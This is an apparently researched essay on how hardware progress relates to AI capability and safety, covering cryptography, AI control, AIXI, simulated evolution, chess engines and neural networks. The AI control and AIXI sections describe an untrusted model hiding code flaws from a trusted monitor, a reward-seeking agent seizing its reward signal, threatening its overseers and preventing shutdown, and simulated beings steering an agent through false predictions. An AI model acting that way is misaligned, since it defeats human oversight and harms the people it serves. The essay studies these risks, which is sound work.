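The security proof assumes that the underlying problem is hard, which nobody has proved. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a scheme that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The assumption behind SIKE was false, although the definition of security was fine. NIST therefore allows organisations to combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers should put as much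 effort into quantum attacks on the new schemes as they have into Shor's algorithm.

### How far AI safety has an equivalent

Parts of AI safety come close to this arrangement. For a program that recognises images, researchers can state exactly that no change to an image below a certain size may alter the program's answer, and for some networks they can prove it. Research on "AI control" uses the idea of a game more directly. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research treated a powerful language model as an attacker trying to hide flaws in computer code. The defender had a weaker, trusted model and limited human checking. Like cryptographers, the researchers did not need to know what the attacker intended, because they tested the defence against the worst behaviour they could devise.

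However, these tests measure how a defence performs without proving that it is secure. A defence that catches every attack its designers think of may still fail against a more capable model that finds a new one. Cryptographers also rely on failed attacks as evidence, but those attacks focus on a few short mathematical problems that anyone can work on for decades.

The larger difference is that an encryption scheme has one purpose and everyone can agree on when it has failed, whereas people do not agree on when a general AI assistant has failed. A rule against harmful advice, for example, requires somebody to decide which advice is harmful, and doctors or lawyers may disagree. Sevilla and Moreno advised alignment researchers to treat a quantum computer simply as a faster machine. That worked for cryptographers because their definition of security already specified how much computing an attacker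 could do. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of safe behaviour that they could update in the same way.

Cryptographers also design the systems they prove theorems about. ML-KEM is a fairly short mathematical procedure, while training a large neural network produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

The present lack of a definition for alignment doesn't show that there will never be one. Cryptography was once in a similar position. For centuries people judged codes mainly by trying to break them, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977, before Goldwasser and Micali defined security for encryption.

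The other reply is that safety researchers need not define good behaviour as a whole. They could define particular disasters, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside computer, and look for guarantees against those. This seems more achievable, although a precise definition still leaves gaps in practice. For example, a correct encryption program can leak its key through the time it takes to run, a kind of leak the simple game above does not cover.

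Even if one of these approaches works, AI researchers have less time than cryptographers had. The first post-quantum standards came 30 years after Shor's algorithm, and a code-breaking quantum computer still does not exist. The AI systems that worry safety researchers already run on current chips, so researchers would have to develop a theory of their safety while people are using them.

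## AIXI and simulated evolution: brute force in place of understanding

Cryptographers know what Shor's algorithm will do once a large enough quantum computer exists, but Nick Bostrom worried that more hardware could let people build a powerful AI system they do not understand. His argument supports a claim that Sevilla and Moreno left as a condition, that a compute overhang would favour less safe algorithms. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and a computer simulation of evolution are test cases for this claim because both might produce very capable AI if anyone had the computing power to run them.

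### Bostrom's argument against faster hardware

The argument in *Superintelligence* goes as follows:

1. Hardware can partly replace software, so better hardware lowers the skill that someone needs to build a powerful AI.
2. Fast computers also encourage brute-force methods, which generate many candidates, test them and discard the failures. People can use such methods without knowing why the winner works.
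3. If these methods tend to produce loose, imprecise designs that are harder to control, then faster hardware makes a catastrophe more likely.

Bostrom made the third step conditional. In an article for The Conversation, he compared building AI from mathematical first principles to working out the answers in an exam, and copying the brain to copying a classmate's work. He thought understanding mattered because he wanted developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system would behave as it grew more intelligent. A developer with enough hardware might build AI without being able to prove any such theorems.

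Bostrom also expected rapid hardware progress to create an overhang. If computers improve quickly, programmers spend less time exploiting each generation of machines, so whoever finds the right program will probably run it on hardware much more powerful than it needs. An AI would then need fewer processors to improve itself, which makes it harder to contain by limiting its access to hardware. Small projects could also compete with large ones, which he thought might add to the danger if large projects are more likely to control their systems and to have acceptable aims. But a large company in a commercial race may be no more careful than a small laboratory.

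Bostrom tentatively concluded that faster hardware is undesirable if one counts the interests of future people as well as people alive now. He accepted that other dangers could reverse this conclusion if they were large enough and superintelligence could remove them. A fast transition might also put a single power in charge, and that power could prevent conflicts that several rivals could not.

*Superintelligence 27* reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei. One starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation. Some step between a bare star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very hard, and it may lie ahead of us. AI is probably not that step, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be as visible as they would have been. If the danger is something else, delaying AI leaves people exposed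 to it for longer. However, a member of the reading group pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising the universe.

She also objects to Bostrom's remark that existing hardware is probably good enough for most uses that help people communicate and deliberate. People could have said the same of machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s, and they would have been wrong.

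### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, began by assuming unlimited computing power. He observed that perfect chess would then be trivial but driving a car would not, because nobody has defined the driving task precisely. He offered AIXI as a precise definition of the whole problem of AI.

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a perception, part of which is a number called the reward. The agent does not know what kind of environment it is in. It assumes only that some computer program could generate it. At step *k*, AIXI outputs

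yₖ = arg max(yₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(yₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(yₘ) Σ(xₘ) [r(xₖ) + … + r(xₘ)] × ξ

where

ξ = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that fits

- yₖ is the action at step *k*, and xₖ is the perception that follows it.
- r(xₖ) is the reward contained in that perception.
- *m* is the last step that the agent plans for.
- Each "max" picks the best action at that step, and each Σ adds up the results over every perception that could follow. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.
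- q is a program that might be the environment. It fits if, given all the actions up to step *m*, it produces all the perceptions up to step *m*, including those the agent has already received.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations count for most.
- ξ, the Greek letter xi that gives AIXI its name, is the total weight of the programs that fit. Researchers call this way of weighting programs the universal prior.

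Suppose the agent has one step left and can press a left or a right button. Only two programs match everything it has seen. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right, and a 12-bit program does the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI presses the left button.

No computer can evaluate this formula exactly, because it would have to run every possible program, and no general method can tell which programs never finish. Hutter noted that a computer could approximate the formula ever more closely and would eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could know when it had done so. A quantum computer would not help, because an ordinary computer with enough time can reproduce anything it does.

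### The cost of the bounded version

Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and lets each run for at most *t* steps at a time:

1. Go through every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep the programs that provably never overstate the reward they can expect to earn.
2. Discard those longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to *t* steps. Each one proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
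4. Carry out the action with the highest claim.

AIXItl runs about 2^*l* programs, so each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. Each program rates its own expected reward. Hutter proved that, judged by these ratings, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the length and time limits whose ratings have a short enough proof of validity. It ignores programs that act well but whose ratings it cannot prove valid.

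Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and later runs may have been larger, so 10^27 is a reasonable round figure for 2026. If AIXItl used that many operations in one cycle and ran each program for a billion steps, it could try 10^18 programs. That would cover every program up to about 60 bits long, or fewer than eight characters of text. Ten times as much computation would add about three bits. A quadratic quantum speedup would double the length to 120 bits, assuming that quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones.

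Useful programs are much longer than that, and there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. The search for proofs in the first step takes even more computation, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), even a model of one person's surroundings would be too long to find this way. The paper raises the same objection to a stronger variant that Susumu Katayama proposed in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018).

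### Why Bostrom expected AIXI to be catastrophic

Bostrom wrote that AIXI would, as far as anyone can tell, destroy the world, and that fortunately the computing power it needs is physically impossible. The danger arises because designers use reward to direct such an agent towards a task, but the agent's goal is the reward signal itself. An agent that understood the world well enough would see that it could get more reward by taking control of the signal. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching the signal off, which would make people an obstacle to its goal.

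Hutter had discussed this danger in 2003. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that this was true of any intelligence superior to ours. If no person controlled the reward, AIXI might tamper with the signal directly. He expected it not to do this, for the sake of its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. But this holds only if tampering puts the agent's survival at risk, and an agent that had secured its power supply as well as its reward would not have to choose between tampering and survival.

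AIXI's behaviour as a physical machine is less certain. Hutter modelled the agent and its environment as two separate computers, neither able to access the other's working memory. A real computer is part of the world it acts on, so AIXI might not foresee that an action would damage its own hardware, and might break itself early on.

A different reward would not easily solve the problem. *MIRI's Approach*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, claims that nobody could yet build a beneficial AI even by brute force. Its example is a Jupiter-sized computer with a simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If the computer is rewarded whenever its cameras show diamonds, it can get the reward by faking the pictures. If the programmers define diamond directly, they must connect their definition to whatever description of the world the computer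 has learned, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. More hardware makes the computer better at pursuing a goal but does not help anyone specify the goal.

### Could someone manipulate the universal prior?

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that AIXI's way of weighing explanations could go wrong even before it chose an action. The universal prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in a few of these universes, work out that agents elsewhere were using the universal prior to make important decisions, and try to influence those decisions.

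They would do this by controlling the part of their universe that the program reads out as its prediction. For a long time they would output exactly what the agent was going to see, so their program would keep its weight. Then, at a moment that mattered, they would output a false prediction that led the agent to act as they wished.

This works only if their program is short enough to compete with an honest one. The honest program has to describe our universe and then locate the agent's camera in it, which might take hundreds of bits. The beings can work out for themselves which agents are worth imitating, so their program only has to describe their universe and a simple place to read their output. If their program were 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times the weight of the honest one.

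Michael Cohen, who has studied agents similar to AIXI, published a reply in 2021 disputing this comparison of lengths. Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because nobody knows the shortest program for either universe. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language can be longer in another.

The beings can deceive the agent only a few times, because a program that makes one definite false prediction no longer fits the evidence and loses all its weight. This limit helps little if a single mistake can be disastrous. For real machines, the stronger reply is that simulating a universe takes so many steps that a time limit like AIXItl's would exclude such programs unless *t* were enormous. Christiano's argument is therefore most threatening for an agent with unlimited computation, which no hardware will provide, although a learned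 system that contains a hidden planner raises a related worry on a smaller scale.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

A genetic algorithm copies the main steps of natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate designs, changes them at random, scores the results, keeps the better ones and repeats. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so a big enough simulation might do the same.

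Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how much computing simulated evolution would take. They assumed about 10^19 insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly (a deliberately high average), and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating a neuron takes between about one operation a second, for very abstract models, and 10^10, for very detailed ones. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. Their own inputs give about 10^34 at the lower end, so the published lower bound seems a thousand times too low.

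Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 forecast of when AI will transform the economy. She used several quantities from biology to estimate the compute needed to train such a system. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the largest, the evolution anchor, as the "compute performed over evolution since the first neurons". Cotra assumed that about 10^21 small animals were alive at a time, each with a nervous system doing the equivalent of 10^4 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, roughly a billion years, this comes to 10^41 operations.

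The two estimates are comparable once the yearly rates are multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| Estimate | Total operations | Compared with a training run of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract neurons, from the 2012 inputs | 3 × 10^41 | 300 trillion times larger |
| Detailed neurons, from the 2012 inputs | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^24 times larger |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 100 trillion times larger |
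| Cotra's anchor, if engineers are 10^10 times more efficient | 10^31 | 10,000 times larger |

In 2012 the power of ordinary computers was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that pace, it would take more than 90 years to close the gap between today's largest runs and 10^41 through hardware alone.

Engineers could probably search for intelligence much more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution mostly selected for other traits, such as immune systems, and kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good way to choose between these figures. For this reason, *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* treats the evolution anchor as an upper bound.

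The estimates may be too low, because they count the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in, and simulating realistic physics could take far more computation. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replied that the simulated creatures might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

A deeper problem is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Any species that can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. If intelligence appeared on only one planet in a million, we would still find ourselves on that planet, and a simulation might need a million attempts. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect does not bias, such as abilities that evolved several times. Octopuses and crows both use tools, although their last common ancestor was a tiny worm-like creature. This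 suggests that evolving tool use from simple nervous systems is not very hard, but it gives little information about the step to human intelligence.

### What a quadratic speedup would do

If a quantum computer could reduce the 10^41 operations needed to rerun evolution to their square root, about 3 × 10^20, the rerun would take three million times fewer operations than today's largest training runs.

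But a quantum search reduces only the number of candidates to check, and each check still takes the full amount of computation. If Cotra's animals lived for about 12 days, there would have been 10^31 of them in all, each needing 10^10 operations to simulate. Grover's algorithm would need about 2.5 × 10^15 repetitions to search them. At a million operations a second, simulating one lifetime would take almost three hours, and the whole search would take about 800 billion years.

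Even this is too generous, because each generation in evolution consists of the altered offspring of the last. A quantum computer could speed up the selection within a generation but could not skip generations. It needs about √(*k* × *N*) checks to find *k* good candidates among *N*. For a generation of 10^21 animals, that would reduce the number of checks by a factor of about 30 billion if only one animal survived, but by a factor of only three if a tenth did. A real population needs many survivors to keep its variety, so a quadratic speedup would probably not make simulated evolution practical.

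### Whether brute force makes a system unsafe

Evolutionary search supports Bostrom's worry about methods that work without understanding. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used it to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits passed the test by acting as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers, which was not what the engineers intended. Bostrom pointed out that a test capturing everything people want would prevent such surprises, but that writing one is the very problem the search was supposed to get around.

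Other brute-force methods are easy to understand. A program that plans a delivery route by measuring every possible route and taking the shortest is crude, but anyone can read its test and prove that no route is shorter. An evolutionary search for intelligence would be harder to understand because it would return another program, whose workings nobody designed, rather than a route that people can inspect. Developers also train neural networks by a kind of search, and get a similarly opaque result with much less computation. So the amount of brute force is a poor guide to how well people understand a system.

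Understanding a system does not make it safe. AIXI came from the mathematical approach that Bostrom preferred, and its formula fits on one line, yet he expected it to be a disaster. Its makers would know exactly how it chose its actions and would still have given it the wrong goal. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on two separate claims, that faster hardware encourages opaque designs and that opacity makes a wrong goal harder to notice and correct. Both are plausible for evolved programs, but neither follows just because a method uses a lot of computation.

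AIXI has also been useful to theorists, although it has never been run. Hutter used the idealised setting to study two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward at every later step, or to "hell", with none. Going left leads to heaven in one environment and to hell in the other. No agent can do well in both, however intelligent it is, because it cannot learn from a mistake that it can never undo. This is a precise reason not to rely on an AI learning safety by trial and error, whatever hardware it runs on. Christiano could ask who might manipulate the universal prior because Hutter and others had defined it exactly.

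Hutter wrote that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem, even if nobody can compute its answers. He also admitted that he had moved the problem of AI to a different level without solving it in practice. Results about AIXI may not apply to systems that have limited time and learn from limited data, so researchers have to check each result against real systems.

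## Chess engines: how speed and better methods trade off

AIXI has remained theoretical, but chess programs went from theory to beating the world champion in less than fifty years. Sevilla and Moreno used that history as their model of how research matures. Chess is also useful for comparing the effects of hardware and software, because the rules stay the same, many old programs still run on new machines, and Elo ratings put every player on one scale. The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

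### Shannon's two kinds of search

A program could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible line to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that there are about 10^120 such lines, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed instead looking a few moves ahead and estimating which side has the better position at that point.

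His estimate was a formula that any chess player could understand. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

The program then chooses a move by minimax, which assumes the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that scores +1.

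Shannon distinguished "type A" programs, which examine every line to a fixed depth, from "type B" programs, which examine only promising lines and follow each until the captures and checks are over. He preferred type B. A type A program looking three moves ahead for each side would need about a billion evaluations per move. At an optimistic one evaluation per microsecond, that would take more than 16 minutes, and the program would still play weakly. By comparison, a chess master who thought aloud for the psychologist Adriaan de Groot considered only 44 positions.

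Early programs of both types were weak. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program on the MANIAC computer that took 12 minutes to look four half-moves (moves by one side) ahead on a reduced 6×6 board. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched to the same depth on a full board in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur.

### What pruning saved

Most programmers followed Shannon's preference for type B programs until the 1970s, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Type A programs then overtook them, helped by faster machines and alpha-beta pruning, a method Shannon did not have.

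His own example shows how pruning works. The program first calculates that White's first move guarantees +1. If the first reply it examines to the second move gives −7, it can drop that move without checking the other two replies, because Black can hold White to −7 or worse. If the first reply to the third move also rules that move out, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move as full minimax.

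The saving grows quickly with depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves:

- Eight half-moves without pruning lead to 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 × 10^12.
- If the program always happens to try the best move first, pruning reduces this to 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million.
- If it tries moves in random order, about 2 billion remain.

In the best case, pruning makes the search 750,000 times smaller. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take nearly 40 years to provide the same gain. Real programs come much closer to the best case than to the result of trying moves in random order, because they try captures first and use shallow searches to guess which moves are good. Some of the gain therefore depends on knowledge of chess.

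### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The computer had 480 special chess chips and searched 200 million positions a second on average. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, attributes the computer's skill to brute force.

Deep Blue's chip designers wrote "Chip speed is secondary" on a slide for Hot Chips, a chip design conference. They wanted the hardware to include every evaluation term from the chess books, along with extra terms for the known weaknesses of computers. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that the team avoided a faster design because it seemed too risky in the time left before the match.

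Arithmetic supports the designers' view. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue, then the fastest chess machine in the world, could examine about 36 billion positions. With that many, plain minimax could not have finished searching seven half-moves ahead, while ideal pruning could have completed twelve. Without pruning, an idea from the 1950s, Deep Blue would have seen barely further ahead than Shannon's imaginary machine.

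### Modern engines on old hardware

A forum user called hippke slowed down a modern chess engine to find out how much of the later progress came from software. The test, described in *Measuring hardware overhang*, used Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016. The engine played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines, with a limit on the number of positions it could search. Hippke then used old speed benchmarks to work out which year's computers could search that many positions, and found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994.

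A second post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), repeated the experiment by halving the thinking time again and again. These are some of its results:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving | Share of points the faster copy should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 | 52% |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 | 55% |
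| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 | 58% |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 | 83% |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 | 87% |

The table shows that the gain from doubling a chess engine's speed falls from hundreds of points on a slow machine to very few on a fast one, so the 70 points per doubling that chess programmers often quote does not hold at every speed. The gain at a given speed also differs between engines. Another program, Houdini 3, was still gaining 79 points per doubling at about four million positions a move.

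This time hippke matched the results to measured chess speeds instead of general processor ratings. On this basis, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, the year of the match, while the PC programs that actually existed reached it only in about 2006. That is a hardware overhang of about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

Even this may be too cautious. Stockfish needed between 68,000 and 137,000 positions a move to match Kasparov, and the post lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions a second, or 1.1 million in three minutes. Hippke warned that the speeds matched to such early years could be off by a factor of a few, but the margin here is about a factor of ten. A program from 2016 needed at least 250,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue, although the two machines counted positions slightly differently, and the ratings of people and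 programs come from separate pools.

### Old engines on modern hardware

The reverse test measures how much an old program gains from a new machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version of this test. He wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, and some apparent software progress might only be programmers adapting their programs to larger computers.

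In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reported that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became only about eight times faster over those years. Giving Stockfish 3 that eightfold boost closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. These games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed that longer ones would give similar results.

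The other comparison used Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s. On a modern machine, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and winning none. The rating gap between Rebel on a 1994 Pentium and Stockfish on a 2020 computer was 1,215 points. Running Rebel on the newer hardware, which was about 200 times faster, closed 274 of those points, so hardware accounts for 23% of the gap and software for 77%.

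The two splits are consistent. Each doubling of hardware speed adds less than the one before, so an old program soon gains little from faster hardware, and the share of progress credited to software grows with the number of years between the programs. A claim like "software accounts for half of progress" therefore means little unless it gives the period. Chess also departs from the simplest trade-off curve, in which a better method multiplies the value of all hardware by the same amount.

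### The production-planning benchmark

Martin Grötschel, a German expert on optimisation, supplied the production-planning example in the 2010 report to the US president. The problem was in linear programming, which means finding the best value of a total, such as profit, when every limit on the quantities is a simple sum. He estimated that it would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003.

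The factor of 43,000 for better algorithms appears to come from a timing test in slides by Gurobi (2015), a company that sells optimisation software. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On a single 2.0 GHz computer, the 1988 version of the CPLEX software took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The 82 years is evidently the 29.8 days multiplied by a thousand to allow for slower machines, since a run that long could not have been timed.

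Critics in a forum discussion, *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, pointed out that the speedup from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem. A method that takes log₂ *N* steps instead of *N* is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million, so people can make the speedup as large as they like by choosing a large enough example.

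Tests on a wider range of problems show smaller gains. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new programs on many problems. It found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had improved about ninefold for linear programming and fiftyfold for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The results varied greatly from problem to problem, and the averages understate the gains from software because the old programs could not solve many of the problems at all. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) ran 20-year-old programs for solving logic puzzles on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

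One jump in this history looks like an insight overhang. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart of the speed of commercial solvers from 1990 to 2019, on which a single new version brought an almost tenfold gain, labeled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". That version added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. (If 2*x* can be at most 5 and *x* must be whole, the program can add the constraint that *x* is at most 2.) Ralph Gomory had published a general way to generate such cuts in 1958, but for decades most specialists thought them useless in practice. The gain came some forty years later, when programmers tried them again with better technique. Even so, mathematicians had stated this problem exactly before Gomory began.

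### Neural engines

Shannon mentioned a program that would adjust its own evaluation formula after each game, but thought the methods of the time were impractical. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which did this with a neural network. It started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. After each batch of games, it adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search had preferred. Training took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

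In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It searched about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, using its network to pick out the few moves worth examining. AlphaZero, the strongest player of its day, was therefore close to Shannon's type B, with a learned selector in place of handwritten rules. The heaviest computation went into training the network instead of searching during games.

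These gains depend on suitable hardware. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, and estimated that on a 1990s Pentium it would need about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level. Leela also lost strength faster than Stockfish as the machine slowed down. Its method, though better on a modern graphics processor, is thus worse on an old desktop.

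Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches in 2020, when they added a small neural network designed to run quickly on ordinary processors. In 2023 they deleted the handwritten evaluation. The program became stronger, but its evaluation now consists of millions of numbers. A player could look up the old version's penalty for a doubled pawn, as in Shannon's formula, but not the network's.

### When speed brought understanding

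For most of this history, people learned little about how to play chess from faster machines. The important ideas, such as pruning, came from programmers trying to make do with slow ones. One exception came in the 1980s, when Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, exhaustively calculated certain endings with only a few pieces by working backwards from every checkmate. He found that two bishops usually beat a lone knight, in up to 66 moves, although experts had believed that the defender could hold a draw. His calculation did not provide an explanation that a player could easily learn.

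AlphaZero's network proved more instructive, but only after a lot of extra work. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether its internal numbers contained ideas that people already use, such as material balance or king safety. They could read many of these from the network with simple formulas, and could see when in training each appeared.

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) then looked for ideas that people did not have:

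1. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play clearly over another.
2. They found a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the preferred lines from the rejected ones, and treated it as a candidate concept.
3. They kept a candidate only if training a weaker version of the network on examples of it made that version choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.
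4. They discarded candidates that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games.
5. They showed examples of the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters and tested them on fresh positions.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson than before. Four players are too few to rule out that practice explains some of the improvement. The concepts are sets of example positions, and even the grandmasters found them hard to put into words.

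Speed therefore led to some understanding, about six years after it had produced AlphaZero. The researchers could copy the network, inspect every number in it and test each candidate idea on new positions. They could also trust AlphaZero's play as a source of good ideas, because it had beaten the best alternative at a game with an undisputed winner. A safety researcher could use the same tools to extract an unfamiliar idea from a powerful AI system, but would have no game result to show that the idea was good.

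## Neural networks: an old method made practical by graphics processors

AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions with a neural network, a method that researchers had known for decades but could seldom use on large problems because training took too long. Between 2009 and 2012, several groups began training neural networks on graphics processors, chips developed for video games. The results improved so much that most AI researchers adopted neural networks within a few years. This is the largest real case of new hardware reviving a known algorithm.

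### The method in the 1980s

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the results for one layer to calculate the next. This takes about as much computation as two or three runs of the network, however many weights there are. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure the effect would take 60 million runs to adjust all the weights once in a network with 60 million weights.

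Convolutional networks also need fewer weights. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Connecting all of them to a layer of 1,000 units would take about 150 million weights. A convolutional layer instead slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights everywhere, because an edge looks much the same in any part of a picture. With 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, the layer needs about 35,000 weights.

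In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The network had about 10,000 weights, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation.

Photographs contain many more pixels and much more varied objects. A network big enough to classify them would have taken weeks or months to train on ordinary processors, so for twenty years nobody really knew how well one would work. Most vision researchers instead chose by hand what a program should measure, such as the direction of the edges in each part of an image, and trained a simple classifier on the measurements.

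### From the first speedups to AlexNet

Graphics processors have to calculate the colours of millions of pixels for games, so they do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network is mostly arithmetic of this type. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, cut the time to train a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. For large networks, their program ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor. Another method, sparse coding, ran only 5 to 16 times faster than before.

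Raina and colleagues were training networks on unlabelled data, one layer at a time. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used graphics cards for plain backpropagation. Their network, which had no convolutional layers, set a record error rate of 0.35% on a standard test of handwritten digit recognition.

Two years later, the method worked on photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network, now known as AlexNet, with 60 million weights, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Training it on 1.2 million photographs took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. If Raina and colleagues' best speedup applied to AlexNet, a dual-core computer would have needed about two years.

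Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a program could make five guesses about what a photograph showed. All five of their entry's guesses were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged seven networks, but a single one would have won easily, with an error of 18.2%.

### What the hardware did not supply

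AlexNet also needed data. LeCun had fewer than 10,000 images in 1989, while ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009, had millions of photographs that people had been paid to label online. AlexNet's 1.2 million training photographs were still too few for a network of its size. Each label named one of 1,000 categories, which gives about 10 bits, so the labels contained some 12 million bits to set the values of 60 million weights. A network with so few labels for its size can memorise its examples without learning anything general.

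To reduce overfitting, the AlexNet team trained on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs and used dropout, which switches off half of the units in some layers at random during training so that none can rely too much on the others. They also replaced the units' usual function with a simpler one, which made a small test network train six times faster. That is equivalent to about two and a half doublings of hardware speed, without new hardware.

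In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to see what 33 years of progress had contributed. A laptop trained it in about 90 seconds instead of three days, roughly 3,000 times faster. But with the original training method, the network made about as many mistakes as it had in 1989. Modern training techniques reduced the mistakes by about 60% without a larger network or more data, and training on about seven times as much data reduced them further. Faster hardware reduced the mistakes only indirectly, by making it practical to try those techniques and use more data.

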